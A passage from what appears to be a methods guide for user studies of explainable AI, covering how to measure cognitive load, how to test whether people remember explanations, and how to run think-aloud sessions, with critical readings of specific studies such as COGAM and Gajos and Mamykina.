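Researchers also change the questions. The original performance scale runs from good at the low end to poor at the high end, so that a high number always means more workload. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo suspect that this confuses people, and recommend showing the definition of each scale on the screen. In *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), a study of people working in teams with machines, participants used seven-point scales and rated their success from "very low" to "very high". Because a high score here means success, researchers have to reverse it before averaging the answers. Rezaeian and colleagues asked their clinicians only two questions, about mental demand and stress. NASA had dropped stress as a separate scale after finding that it overlapped with frustration.

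Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, in *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), found that the original report on the questionnaire included a test of validity but no figure for reliability and no test of how the six ratings group together. The missing test of grouping matters because a longer explanation might raise mental demand and lower frustration, leaving the average unchanged. Reporting all six ratings alongside the average would reveal this, but Pahr and Di Bartolomeo point out that six separate tests need a stricter threshold for significance.

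### Timing people

Software can record how long an explanation stays on the screen and how long people take to decide, which adds no work for them and almost none for the researcher. Unlike ratings, these times don't depend on people's judgments of their own mental effort.

The times are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Someone who spends four seconds on an explanation may have found it very clear or may have skipped it, and someone who spends two minutes may have been confused, careful or doing something else. Rezaeian and colleagues attribute the clinicians' slower diagnoses at low AI confidence to caution, but another researcher might have counted the extra time as evidence of a heavy load.

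A question that people can answer only from the explanation helps distinguish those who read it quickly from those who didn't read it. For the house table, the question might be whether an extra bathroom or an extra hundred square feet adds more to the price. It also helps to record reading time and decision time separately, because an explanation that is quick to read may take a long time to apply. Times have a long upper tail because a few people step away during the task, so researchers usually analyse the logarithm of the time. Equal differences in the logarithm correspond to equal percentage differences in the time.

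### Secondary tasks, eyes and bodies

In a secondary-task study, people do something simple while they read an explanation, such as pressing a key whenever they hear a tone that sounds at random moments. They respond more slowly if the explanation is taking up most of their working memory. Their response times show how load changes from moment to moment, which a rating at the end cannot show.

The researcher has to measure how fast each person responds to the tones without the explanation, and the tones also add load. People can also choose which task to prioritize. Someone who focuses on the tones will respond quickly but read poorly, so the explanation will look easy unless the researcher also checks what the person understood. The method doesn't suit a think-aloud session, because talking is already a second task.

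Measuring bodily signals avoids the extra task. Pupils widen and heart rhythm changes with mental effort. Paas and colleagues used electrodes to record small variations in heart rate that repeat 0.07 to 0.14 times per second, which earlier researchers had found to shrink as effort increased. They recorded students from four minutes before a training program until four minutes after it, with rest periods for comparison. They concluded that the method was neither reliable nor sensitive enough, while the nine-point rating was both. This was one study with early 1990s equipment, so it doesn't rule out modern sensors, but it shows that a physical signal isn't automatically better than a rating.

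Body signals also respond to things other than load. Pupils react to light, so a dark chart and a white page of text will produce different pupil sizes even if they are equally hard to follow. Eye tracking is more useful for finding out where people looked. If someone spent four seconds on the explanation and never looked at the factors, that explains the reading time. A long look is more ambiguous, since people linger over what interests them as well as what puzzles them.

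### Predicting load from the display

All these measures require people to read a display. In *COGAM*, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) looked for a way to calculate cognitive load from the display itself, so that a designer could set a limit on the load before showing an explanation to anyone.

The study used charts that explain predicted house prices. The simplest chart has one bar for each attribute, and the bar's length shows the factor by which to multiply that attribute. This is the house table in graphical form, with the same factors for all houses. A more faithful display has a graph for each attribute, with a curve that can rise steeply in one range and flatten in another. COGAM, short for Cognitive-GAM, combines the two, using curves for the attributes that need them and bars for those that a straight line describes well. It leaves out the least important attributes.

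To count the load of a curve, Abdul and colleagues divide it at its turning points. A curve that only rises is one chunk, and one that rises, falls and rises again is three. The idea comes from earlier research in which people took longer to understand graphs with more changes of direction. The total load is then proportional to

C + αL + βB

where C is the number of chunks in all the curves, L is the number of straight-line graphs and B is the number of bars. The weights α and β show how much a straight-line graph and a bar count for, compared with one chunk of a curve.

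To estimate the weights, the researchers timed 305 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks. Each person saw one of 27 displays, which had 4, 8 or 12 attributes and different proportions of curves, straight-line graphs and bars. The instructions warned people to study the display because it would be gone when the questions came. This gave them a reason not to skip it, but it also means that the times are for memorising a display, which may be harder than using one that stays in view. The fitted equation was

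log(time) = 0.039C + 0.071L + 0.048B + other terms

where the other terms include the person's age and how accurately they recalled the display.

A display of 12 bars contributes 12 × 0.048 = 0.576 to the logarithm of reading time. Suppose a designer drops two of the attributes and redraws two others as curves with three chunks each. The remaining 8 bars and the 6 chunks contribute 8 × 0.048 + 6 × 0.039 = 0.618. If the logarithm is natural, the difference of 0.042 means that the new display takes about 4% longer to read, which is a small increase if the curves make the explanation much more faithful. A display with all 12 attributes drawn as straight-line graphs would take about 32% longer to read than one with 12 bars, which supports the decision to use bars.

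These predictions are much less reliable than the three decimal places suggest. The equation has an R² of 0.34, so it accounts for about a third of the variation in log reading time, including any contributed by age and recall. It might predict which of two displays takes longer to read on average, but not how long a particular person will take.

There is also a problem with the 0.039. Abdul and colleagues first fitted an equation with separate terms for the number of curves (0.385 each) and the number of chunks in them (−0.073 each). So among displays with the same number of curves, those with more turning points took less time, the opposite of what counting chunks assumes, perhaps because people gave up on the most complicated curves. The number of chunks rose almost in step with the number of curves, at about 0.293 curves per chunk, so the researchers merged the two terms (0.293 × 0.385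 − 0.073 ≈ 0.04). The merged figure is reasonable for curves with the usual three or four chunks, but it isn't evidence that each turning point adds to the load. With the original equation, the redesigned display in the example would take about 15% longer than the 12 bars, not 4%.

The published weights appear to contain a mistake. Dividing the other coefficients by 0.039 gives an α of about 1.8, as published, but a β of about 1.2. The published β is 0.686, which is roughly the coefficient for bars divided by the one for straight-line graphs. The conclusion that bars are quicker to read than straight-line graphs still holds. But a β of 0.686 makes a bar count for less than a chunk of a curve, when in the fitted equation it counts for more. In the example, the published β gives the mixed display 40% more load than the 12 bars, whereas the fitted coefficients give 7%. For reusing the method,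 the coefficients are a better starting point than the published weights, and new reading times would be better still.

### Testing the prediction

In the main comparison, new participants each saw one of three explanations of the same 12-attribute system: bars only, curves only, or a mixture. Abdul and colleagues chose a mixture that they had calculated to be especially good, with about the accuracy of the curves and the load of the bars, so the conditions favoured the idea. They report 398 participants, but the three groups (130, 131 and 120) add up to 381.

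People read the mixture about as quickly as the bars, and they read both more quickly than the curves (p = .0043). They also recalled both better. But their ratings of mental effort didn't differ. The average was 5.77 out of 7, so the ratings may have had little room to rise, and each person had seen only one explanation and had nothing to compare it with. A researcher relying on the ratings alone would have concluded that all three explanations were equally demanding.

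Reading time was also a misleading guide to how well people could use an explanation. The researchers put the explanation back on the screen and asked how much the price would change if an attribute went from one value to another. People with the curves, which had taken the longest to read, gave the most accurate answers. Those with the bars gave the least accurate, and those with the mixture were in between (p < .0001). The bars were a less accurate account of house prices, which may explain part of the difference. But they also left people to do the multiplication, which the reading time didn't include. One participant complained that "the multipliers relied on me doing a large portion of the math". With a curve, people could compare its height at the two values.

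It is unclear which display people found easiest. Abdul and colleagues report in one passage that people rated the bars and the mixture as easier to understand than the curves, but in another that the bars were the least easy.

The screening limits how far any of these results apply. People had to score at least 80% on a test of reading charts to take part. Of the 1,858 who attempted the main study, only 398 passed, or about 21%, and the rate for the first study was similar (305 of 1,318). All of them were already experienced online workers with high approval ratings. Screening makes sense for finding out whether a curve takes longer to read than a bar, because people who can't read either would mostly add noise. But it makes the results a poor basis for choosing an explanation for the public, since the other four fifths might take much longer over the curves, or might give up on them and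 record very short times. Abdul and colleagues conclude that most lay users aren't qualified to interpret explanations like these, which for many designers will matter more than the difference between the charts.

The more recent *Synthetic TLX* (2026) instead proposes using simulated agents to predict people's NASA-TLX scores before anyone attempts the task. Even a perfect forecast would be only as informative as the questionnaire. In the COGAM comparison, for instance, correctly predicting that everyone would rate their effort at about 5.8 would not have helped a designer choose.

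### Signs of difficulty in conversations with AI

Counting chunks works for a fixed chart, but people now get many explanations in conversation, where each reply depends on what they ask. A questionnaire after every reply would interrupt their work, so two groups of researchers have instead looked for signs of cognitive load in the transcripts.

Lepine, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Precision Proactivity*, gave 34 finance professionals up to 10 hours to value a fictional tyre company with help from ChatGPT. They divided the job into 101 small tasks and estimated the intrinsic load of each from characteristics such as how many parts a person has to coordinate. They measured extraneous load by how poorly the AI's replies connected with the tasks the user was asking about. Experts then graded each part of the finished reports. Where extraneous load was one standard deviation higher, quality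 was about 0.47 points lower on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 0.15 points for intrinsic load. The link between extraneous load and quality was clear among less experienced professionals but not statistically significant among more experienced ones. Replies that moved on to tasks the user hadn't asked about seemed to be the most damaging.

Lepine and colleagues call their figures proxies for load. The formula measures disorder in the text, not what the reader did with it, and a professional might skip three irrelevant paragraphs without any strain. The study was also observational, so it doesn't show that disorderly replies caused the worse work. Someone who is already lost may write a muddled request and get a muddled reply, and in the transcripts, disorder in a request did carry over slightly to the next reply.

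In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) looked for breakdowns in more than 84,000 conversations about money and health that users of ChatGPT and Gemini had agreed to share. One sign of a breakdown was a repeated request, which their software identified by comparing the wording of each message with all the earlier ones. The other was a message saying that the AI's reply was confusing. The table shows how the odds of each sign changed when a conversation about money included a certain kind of request. A figure of 2 means twice the odds, and a figure below 1 means lower odds.

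| Kind of request | Repeated request | Confusion about a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a simple fact | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Complex research | 2.13 | 1.28 |
| Learning about a financial topic | 1.80 | 2.57 |
| Creating something, such as a document | 1.60 | 1.65 |

The figures for learning match what cognitive load theory predicts, since learners have to connect several unfamiliar ideas at once. Length alone predicted difficulty poorly. In the conversations about money, longer replies were associated with less confusion when they had few content words for their length, and with more confusion when they had many.

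Repetition is the weaker of the two signs because people who ask for a document often want a second version, and may repeat their request without finding anything hard to understand. Longer conversations also give people more chances to repeat themselves, and the analysis doesn't adjust for the number of messages. The odds of repeating a request were about four times as high for Gemini users as for ChatGPT users, but people chose their own system, so the difference may reflect different users or habits as well as harder replies.

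Both signs also miss people who give up and leave, and people who misunderstand a reply without noticing. Wang and colleagues don't claim to measure cognitive load directly, and say their signs still need checking against established load scales. For now, logs like these are most useful for finding explanations to study properly.

### Which measures to combine

For most comparisons of explanations, a sensible minimum is an effort rating after each case, separate times for reading and deciding, and a few questions that people can answer only from the explanation. Together these take perhaps a minute per case and cover one another's main weaknesses:

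| Time | Rated effort | Answers | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Low | Right | The explanation is easy to use |
| Short | Low | Wrong | People skipped it, or thought they had understood it |
| Long | High | Right | It works, but busy people may not bother with it |
| Long | High | Wrong | It is too hard for these people |
| Long | Low | Right | People were unhurried or distracted |

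Studies that combine performance and mental effort into one score should always report the separate figures too. A common formula for mental efficiency is (P − E) ÷ √2, where P is performance and E is rated effort, each in standard deviations from the average. This formula can give the same score to someone who worked hard and did well as to someone who barely tried and did badly, though those two people need different explanations.

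NASA-TLX is worth adding when the source of the load matters, for example when a designer needs to know whether people felt rushed or frustrated. It is too long to repeat after every case, but using it once per explanation is usually enough. Eye tracking is worth the expense if the main doubt is whether people look at the explanation at all. A secondary task suits a laboratory study of which part of an explanation causes the strain.

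The researcher should decide before collecting data which measure will settle the comparison, because with six scales and two times, at least one is likely to differ by chance. A small pilot will show whether the ratings cluster near one end of the scale, as they may have done in the COGAM study. If they do, having each person try both explanations, with half the people taking them in each order, makes a difference in the ratings easier to detect.

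## Measuring whether people remember an explanation

People can find an explanation easy to read and still be unable to use it a minute later. One participant in the COGAM study said the charts were easy to understand while looking at them, "but when I wasn't it was so hard for me". Reading times and effort ratings don't reliably detect this problem. To find out what people remember, a researcher has to take the explanation away and test them.

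### When memory matters

Testing whether people remember an explanation is worthwhile only if they will have to manage without it. Some people can't see the explanation when they need it. A driver can read in the manual how a car decides when to brake, but can't read it while the car is braking. Others could open the explanation but seldom will, because it is behind a link or takes several seconds to load. Other explanations are meant to teach. A trainee estate agent who studies the house table to learn what the AI system gives weight to should need the table less each week.

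Memory matters much less if the explanation appears beside every output. A loan officer who sees the weights next to each application can reread them, so supported understanding and reading time are better measures. A memory test could even favour the wrong design, since a long table may be excellent for looking things up but impossible to memorise. Remembering an explanation can also mislead people, because the factors in a local table apply only to similar houses, and what people memorised may be wrong once developers retrain the AI system.

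The instructions should also match the situation in which people would use the explanation. Abdul and colleagues warned people that the display would disappear, which suits an explanation that people set out to learn. Bin Rawshan and colleagues told people not to copy down the decision tree because they would see it again, which is closer to how people come across explanations at work. People study harder when they expect a memory test, so scores from the two kinds of experiment aren't comparable.

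### Scoring the factors people recall

The most direct test is to ask people to recall the factors. Bo and colleagues asked for the factor for each attribute, first for houses in general, then for typical houses and for large ones. They scored answers by absolute error, |r − w|, where r is the recalled factor and w is the true one.

This was cued recall, because the names of the attributes were on the screen. It also partly tested reasoning, because people could type in values for an imaginary house while they answered. Someone who had forgotten a factor could try different numbers until the price looked sensible. Those who had studied local explanations had never seen general factors, so they had to infer them.

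*Transferable XAI* (2026) tests whether people can carry an explanation of one prediction, such as the risk of diabetes, over to another, such as the risk of heart disease. It scores recall by percentage error, 100 × |r − w| ÷ |w|, because people tend to make larger errors on larger numbers. The choice of score can change the result. Suppose that someone misremembers three numbers from the local house table, for a 66-year-old house with 1.75 bathrooms:

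| Item | True | Recalled | Absolute error | Percentage error | Effect on the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathrooms | −$2,200 | −$3,200 | $1,000 | 45% | $1,750 |
| Age, per year | $190 | $1,190 | $1,000 | 526% | $66,000 |
| Adjustment | $396,000 | $416,000 | $20,000 | 5% | $20,000 |

Absolute error makes the mistakes about bathrooms and age look equally serious, although one of them changes the price by $66,000. Percentage error picks out the mistake about age, but it makes the mistake about bathrooms look nine times as bad as the one about the adjustment, even though the adjustment mistake affects the price far more. If people need the factors to work out prices, a better score multiplies each error by a typical value of the attribute, as in the last column.

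Percentage error can also give a worse score to someone who remembers more. Someone who answers zero for every factor gets a 100% error each time, while someone who remembers the right size but the wrong sign gets a 200% error. *Transferable XAI* takes the logarithm of the percentage error so that a few extreme answers don't dominate the average. But the logarithm of zero is undefined, so researchers who do this have to decide beforehand how to score a perfect answer.

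People who forget the exact numbers may still remember roughly how the factors compare, which is enough for many decisions. *Transferable XAI* tests this separately. For each attribute, participants say whether its factor works in the same direction for both predictions, then choose one of five levels for how much its size changes, from "more than 1.5 times smaller" to "more than 1.5 times larger".

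### Redrawing and recognising a chart

An explanation made of curves has no factors to write down. Abdul and colleagues instead gave people an empty chart and asked them to draw the curve from memory. For an attribute that the explanation showed as a bar, people set the multiplier. The researchers then turned each person's answers into a working model. They fitted a smooth curve through the drawing, ran it on houses they had set aside, and compared its contributions to the price with those of the original explanation. The score for this reconstruction is

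R² = 1 − Σ(e − u)² ÷ Σ(e − ē)²

where e is the original's contribution for a house, u is the contribution from the person's drawing, and ē is the average of e.

Suppose living area adds $100,000, $150,000 and $200,000 to the prices of three houses, and a person's drawing gives $110,000, $150,000 and $190,000. Measured in thousands of dollars, the squared errors sum to 200 and the squared distances from the average sum to 5,000, so R² is 0.96. A flat line at $150,000 would score 0. A drawing with the right slope but $100,000 too high would score −5, even though the person remembered how much each extra square foot adds. Some researchers calculate R² by squaring the correlation, which would give this drawing a perfect 1, so a paper should state which version it used.

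Abdul and colleagues also compared the rebuilt models with the true house prices. This score, which they call recall faithfulness, is useful because a person can remember a poor explanation perfectly.

In the recognition test, people matched unlabeled charts to the names of the attributes, scoring one point for each correct match. The average was 3.16 out of 4, with no significant difference between the bars, the curves and the mixture. The reconstruction scores did differ, and were clearly worst for the curves (p < .0001). If only recognition had been tested, all three would have seemed equally memorable. Guessing also inflates recognition scores, since someone who matches four names to four charts at random will get one right on average.

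Abdul and colleagues tested recall before recognition because a recognition test shows people the answers. They also measured how many digits and how large a visual pattern each person could hold in mind, which lets a researcher check whether one group simply had better memories.

### Predicting without the explanation

Forward simulation tests whether people can use what they remember. For each of 30 houses, Bo and colleagues had people estimate the AI system's prediction without the factors, estimate it again with the factors in view, and then see the correct answer. The error in the first estimate measures sustained understanding, and the error in the second estimate measures supported understanding. People also estimated the explanation's own total, a task Bo and colleagues call explanation evocation. This helps distinguish poor memory from an unfaithful explanation.

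People made their early estimates before they had seen many explanations, so an average over all 30 houses mixes learning with remembering. Estimates for the later houses better reflect what people retained. People also saw the AI system's real prediction after every house, and might have learned to predict it from that feedback alone. A comparison group that gets the feedback but no explanation would show how much the explanation added.

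Bin Rawshan and colleagues used a similar test with 340 people, who predicted which of two labels an AI system would give to a wine or a mushroom. The explanation was in view for some cases and not for others. When the explanation was a set of rules, accuracy on mushrooms was 78.7% with the rules in view and 63.9% without them, and accuracy on wine was 74.8% with them and 63.9% without. Guessing would give 50%, so people kept about half of their advantage over guessing when the rules were out of view. When the explanation was a set of weights, accuracy did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

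Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that people internalise weights more easily than rules. That may be right, but people who saw the weights for mushrooms were only 65.6% accurate even with them in view, when following the weights perfectly would have scored about 90%, so they had little advantage to lose once the weights were hidden. Participants also only had to choose between two labels, so someone who remembered which attributes raise or lower the total could do well without remembering any numbers, but might do badly if asked to estimate a price.

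### A formula for forgetting

Bin Rawshan and colleagues also built CoXAM, a computer model that simulates how people use rules and weights. Its equation for memory comes from ACT-R, a general model of human thinking developed by the psychologist John Anderson and his colleagues. Each stored item, such as the factor for bathrooms, has an activation, which rises whenever the person reads or recalls the item and falls as time passes:

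A = ln(Σ Δt^−0.5) − m + ε

Here Δt is the number of seconds since a past use of the item, and the sum runs over all its past uses. The variable m is the number of ways the item fails to match what the person is trying to remember, and ε is random noise. The person recalls the item with the highest activation, as long as that activation is above a threshold.

Suppose someone read the factor for bathrooms 10, 60 and 300 seconds ago. The three terms are 0.316, 0.129 and 0.058. Their sum is 0.503, and its logarithm is −0.69. With the kind of noise that CoXAM uses, the chance of recall is 1 ÷ (1 + e^((τ − A) ÷ s)), where A is now the activation before noise, τ is the threshold and s is the size of the noise. The table uses a threshold of −2.5 and a noise of 0.5, both chosen only for illustration.

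| When the person read the factor | Activation before noise | Chance of recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 60 and 300 seconds ago | −0.69 | 97% |
| Once, 300 seconds ago | −2.85 | 33% |
| The same three readings, a day later | −4.6 | 1.5% |

Under this equation, waiting four times as long lowers activation by as much as doubling the number of readings raises it. The person would need to read the factor about 24 times to have an even chance of recalling it a day later.

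The equation also predicts mix-ups. In the house table with two sets of factors, a bathroom is worth $16,000 in a small house and $57,000 in a large one. Suppose someone has to price a large house after reading the factor for large houses five minutes ago and the one for small houses ten seconds ago. The correct factor has an activation of −2.85. The wrong one starts at −1.15 and loses 1 because it belongs to the wrong kind of house, which leaves −2.15. That is still higher, so the person will probably recall $16,000.

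These figures are not yet a sound basis for planning a training course. Bin Rawshan and colleagues didn't test the memory equation over a delay, since the whole session took 51 minutes on average. They also didn't ask people to recall individual factors or thresholds, so they could test it only indirectly, through people's predictions. CoXAM's accuracy correlated closely with people's across conditions (r = .91), but the researchers had already fitted the threshold and two other settings to each person's answers to the same cases.

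A much simpler model, which followed the decision tree and made occasional random errors, did better than the memory model on the mushroom rules. Its BIC, which penalises extra parameters, was 47.1 against 52.5, where lower is better. The memory model should have been especially useful here, because accuracy dropped most for these rules when the explanation disappeared. Its equation is still a good source of hypotheses, such as that people will confuse two sets of factors if they have just used one of them.

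### What people learn while an AI system helps them

People may also remember something about the subject itself. A buyer who has seen many house tables might learn what makes houses expensive without trying to. Researchers call this incidental learning.

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tested what people remembered with questions about food. People saw two meals and chose the one with more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados contain a lot of fat. There were three different questions for each of eight facts, so memorising the answer to one was not enough. People answered one question before getting any help with that fact, one with help and one afterwards, with all 24 questions mixed together. For some facts, chosen at random, the help came from a simulated AI. For the others, people only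 got feedback after they answered, either with or without an explanation.

In the first experiment, with 251 people, the AI recommended a meal and explained why. People made better choices with this help, but they learned no more about the facts in the explanations than about facts for which they were only told whether their answers were right. In the second, 268 people chose a meal before they saw the recommendation and explanation, and could then change their minds. Their choices again improved, but they didn't learn. In the third, 221 people saw the explanation without a recommendation and had to work out the answer from it. They made better choices and also learned, and a repeat with 300 people had the same result.

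Gajos and Mamykina suggest that a recommendation removes the need to think about the explanation. This fits the cost-benefit account, since reading the explanation is extra work for someone who already has an answer. But they only inferred how hard people were thinking from how much people learned. They tested each design in a separate experiment, so they didn't compare the three designs directly. The simulated AI was always right, so the results don't show what people would have learned from a mistaken explanation.

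In *Influence of prior and task generated emotions on XAI explanation retention*, Richter, Schütze and colleagues (2025) tested whether people's mood affects how well they remember an explanation. Their 24 participants, all students, answered ten questions about themselves, then spent five minutes remembering a frightening event (15 people) or a happy one (9 people). After they had made a choice in a lottery, an on-screen robot called Flobi estimated how willing they were to take risks and explained how each of their ten answers had affected the estimate. For example, it might tell someone that their left-leaning politics suggested they were less fond of risk. Finally, the students named aloud all the attributes, such as politics, that they could remember, then sorted each attribute by whether it had raised or lowered the estimate.

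The two groups remembered similar numbers of attributes (p = .69). Richter and colleagues conclude that earlier emotions don't influence retention, but with groups this small, the study could reliably detect only a very large difference, about 1.2 standard deviations. The students had also answered a question about every attribute before Flobi explained anything, so they may have remembered the questions rather than the explanation.

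The sorting test gave weak evidence of an effect (p = .074), but the analysis treats the 240 answers as independent even though each student gave ten of them. The most striking difference came from a programming error, which gave most students a wrong explanation of how their attitude to the future had affected the estimate. When sorting this attribute, 12 of the 15 students in the fearful group (80%) gave the answer that matched Flobi's explanation, compared with 4 of the 9 in the happy group (44%). Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Still, the error illustrates a problem with scoring memory for explanations, because a student who sorted this attribute correctly from common sense would have counted as having forgotten.

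### Remembering the answers instead of the rule

People can also do well on a memory test without having learned what the researcher wanted to teach. This happened in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025), where participants directed a simulated self-driving car through a city. At each junction an assistant suggested a turn and explained why, but about 30% of its suggestions were wrong. Participants knew that if the explanation mentioned something irrelevant, such as the weather or the radio, the suggestion was wrong and they should do the opposite.

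The explanations were sentences, decision trees or pictures of the road with the important parts highlighted. After the first study, a few of the 30 participants said they had found it easier to memorise all the correct explanations than to learn the rule. This was easiest with the sentences, because there were only six. For the next study, Silva and colleagues increased the number of sentences to 47, made the decision tree larger and varied the colours in the pictures. They tried these on 12 more people, and none managed to memorise the correct explanations.

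The shortcut casts some doubt on a main result of the first study, that people accepted wrong advice less often with sentences than with highlighted pictures (p = .002). Sentences may help people spot bad reasoning, or six sentences may be easy to memorize. Silva and colleagues found no significantly different trends when they tried the new versions, but their trial had only 12 people, too few to rule out a change.

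A forward simulation test has the same weakness if its cases resemble the practice cases. Someone who remembers that the AI system priced a three-bathroom house at $500,000 can give the same answer for the next three-bathroom house without knowing any factors. To prevent this, researchers can work out what answer a person would give to each test case by copying the most similar practice case, then choose cases where that answer clearly differs from the one that follows from the explanation.

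### Testing too soon

Researchers usually test people's memory of an explanation minutes after showing it. Bo and colleagues asked participants for the factors at the end of a session with a median length of 96 minutes, and Abdul and colleagues tested recall soon after people finished studying the charts. *Transferable XAI* and the study of emotions also tested people within one session. Someone who reads an explanation during training and needs it the following week has to remember it for much longer.

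A longer delay may not only lower all the scores but also change which explanation people remember best. In the ACT-R equation, a factor that someone read once, ten seconds ago, has an activation of −1.15, and one that they read three times about five minutes ago has −1.75. So in an immediate test, they are more likely to recall the factor they saw last. A day later, the activations are about −5.7 and −4.6, so they are more likely to recall the factor they read three times. This is only what the equation predicts, but it is a good reason not to assume that the explanation people remember best after five minutes will still be the one they remember best after a week.

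The delay between the explanation and the memory test should match the gap people will face in practice. If estate agents will see the explanation in a training session on Monday and use the AI system from Thursday, the researcher should test them on Thursday. Some participants won't return, and those who do may be the ones who remember most, so researchers should report how many dropped out of each group. Online participants can also keep notes or a screenshot, and a bonus for accurate recall, like the one Bo and colleagues paid, gives them a reason to do so.

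### Recall without use

People can score high on recalling an explanation but struggle to apply it, as with the bars in the COGAM study. Others who have forgotten every number may still predict well from a rough sense of which attributes matter.

Asking the same person to recall the factors and estimate a price lets researchers separate errors in memory from errors in using the factors. Suppose the house table gives $336,000 for a house. The factors a person recalls would give $350,000, but the person estimates $400,000. Faulty memory accounts for $14,000 of the error, and the other $50,000 comes from how the person used the factors. A more memorable explanation would help this person little, because they need one with easier arithmetic.

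## Planning and running a think-aloud session

If participants say their thoughts aloud, the researcher may hear how someone who remembered the factors still mispriced a house. The person may have left out the adjustment, multiplied by the wrong number, or stopped halfway and guessed. The researcher can't tell these mistakes apart from a score alone.

### What people can put into words

The usual justification for think-aloud studies comes from a theory of memory. Ericsson and Simon (1980) argue in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people can report only what they are attending to or remember attending to. Someone who adds 3 and 4 can report the 7 but not how they got it, because the answer comes straight from long-term memory. Multiplying 17 by 45 in their head produces intermediate results, such as 315, which they can say as they come up.

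Ericsson and Simon divide reports into three levels, according to how much extra work the person does to produce them:

- At Level 1, people say something that is already in words in their mind, such as "one point seven five times seventeen thousand".
- At Level 2, they put into words something that wasn't, such as "that bar's a lot longer than the others".
- At Level 3, they select, work out or explain something in order to report it. An example is "I left out the age because most old houses here have new kitchens", said because the researcher asked for a reason.

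They trusted the first two levels more because those reports contain only thoughts that the task had already produced. Finding words for a picture may slow people down, but it shouldn't send their thinking in a new direction. Giving a reason can, because people have to look for one, and they may find one that played no part in what they did. A researcher who asks why someone ignored the age of a house may also be the first to make them think about it. (In the experiments that Ericsson and Simon reviewed, having to give reasons often changed how well people did.)

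A verbal report can contain a reason without being Level 3. A participant who mutters "it's old, so it'll be cheaper" while working out a price is still thinking about the price rather than explaining their reasoning to someone else.

The theory also implies that people can report little about some of their thinking. An estate agent who recognises a fair price at a glance may be unable to explain how, so a short transcript from an expert isn't evidence of careless reading.

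### The question and the participants

Think-aloud suits questions about what people do with an explanation, such as what they read first, which parts they skip and where they lose track. *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998) recommends listing beforehand the ways someone could do the task, to help analyse what people say. For the house table, people might multiply all four factors, use only the largest one, adjust the price of the previous house, or ignore the table. This list helps a researcher interpret a fragment like "bit more than the last one".

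The question also determines which cases to show. Zhang and Lim (2022), in *Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process*, studied how people recognise emotions in a voice, and how they use or misunderstand explanations from an AI system that does the same. They showed their 14 participants only voice clips that the system had predicted and explained correctly. That is reasonable for finding confusing displays, but nobody could over-rely on the system because it never gave a wrong answer.

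Whether to recruit novices or experts depends on which problems the researcher wants to find. In *Dataset resulting from the user study on comprehensibility of explainable AI algorithms*, Bobek, Korycińska and colleagues (2024) surveyed 149 candidates to choose 39 participants for a study of a system that classified mushrooms as edible or not. Eight studied computing and related subjects, 18 studied the social sciences and humanities, and 13 were officially certified mushroom experts. They all saw the same 14 slides, which explained the system through statistics, weights, rules and counterfactuals.

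In *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans* (Bobek, Rak and colleagues, 2024), the students suggested many improvements to the displays, while the experts criticised the data. Every expert said that whether a mushroom is poisonous depends on its species. Some experts stopped interpreting the slides and talked about the biology of mushrooms, either because they couldn't read the chart and fell back on what they knew, or because they considered the chart useless for identifying a species. A designer would respond very differently to these two problems, so it is worth asking participants at the end of the session which reason applied.

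Some people know too much about the system to take part. Anjara, Janik and colleagues (2023), in *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols*, invited 20 oncologists to judge an AI system that predicted whether lung cancer would return after treatment. Eleven agreed, but the researchers left one out of the analysis because that person had helped to develop the model. The other ten all worked in the same hospital department, so those who went first could have told the others what to expect. (How many people are enough depends on what the researcher wants to claim.)

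Researchers can also study people in groups. In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2026) gave explanations of an AI system to 12 individuals and 8 focus groups. The participants, all new to AI, used the explanations to do tasks and to decide whether the system should go into use. According to an earlier version of the paper (2024), individuals examined the explanations in more depth and did better on the tasks. Groups built a shared understanding and found arguments for and against the system, but they relied heavily on social dynamics.

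Individual sessions are better for finding out how people read an explanation. In a group, people talk to one another instead of thinking aloud, and one person who understands the display can hide everyone else's confusion. A group makes more sense when people would make the decision together in real life, for example when residents debate whether their council should adopt a system.

### Tutorial, comprehension check and practice

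A tutorial prevents some misunderstandings that the researcher may want to find. Anjara and colleagues showed the oncologists a one-minute video about the purpose of the system but didn't explain its display. For one patient, the display showed a 61% risk of relapse, with the records of a few similar patients as the explanation. Seven of the ten oncologists said that the explanation confused or misled them. Some thought the AI had compared the patient with only two or three others, when its prediction drew on more than a thousand. A tutorial would probably have prevented this mistake.

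Zhang and Lim first gave all their participants a tutorial on every type of explanation, including a coloured bar that marked the moments in a voice clip that mattered most to the AI. One participant still thought the bar showed the tone of voice rising and falling. This kind of mistake is more worrying for a designer because the tutorial hadn't prevented it. A sensible rule is to give participants as much training as real users will get.

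A comprehension check then shows who has understood the tutorial. For a later experiment, Zhang and Lim had people pick out the important words from a coloured bar and identify easy differences between two voices. They admitted only those who answered everything correctly. In a small think-aloud study, it is usually better to record the result and let everyone continue, because the designer most needs to hear what confuses the people who fail.

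People also need practice at thinking aloud, since they tend to explain themselves when someone is listening. Ericsson and Simon suggest having them multiply 24 by 36 in their heads while thinking aloud. People who are doing this well sound disjointed ("carry the 2", "fourteen", "one forty four"), and the person running the session shouldn't ask for full sentences.

Anjara and colleagues had the oncologists practise by talking through their choice of shoes that morning, then told them which of their statements were thoughts and which were analyses. For example, "It is raining outside, so I should not wear white shoes" counted as a thought, while explaining that they had chosen brown shoes because rain wouldn't mark them counted as an analysis. This feedback is worth copying, but the oncologists had chosen their shoes hours earlier, so they were practising remembering rather than thinking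 aloud. Solving a small problem on the spot would be closer to what participants do in the session itself.

Bobek and colleagues instead played a recording of someone thinking aloud while using a website. They chose a website that had nothing to do with mushrooms or AI, so that the recording wouldn't suggest how to interpret the slides.

### Arranging the trials

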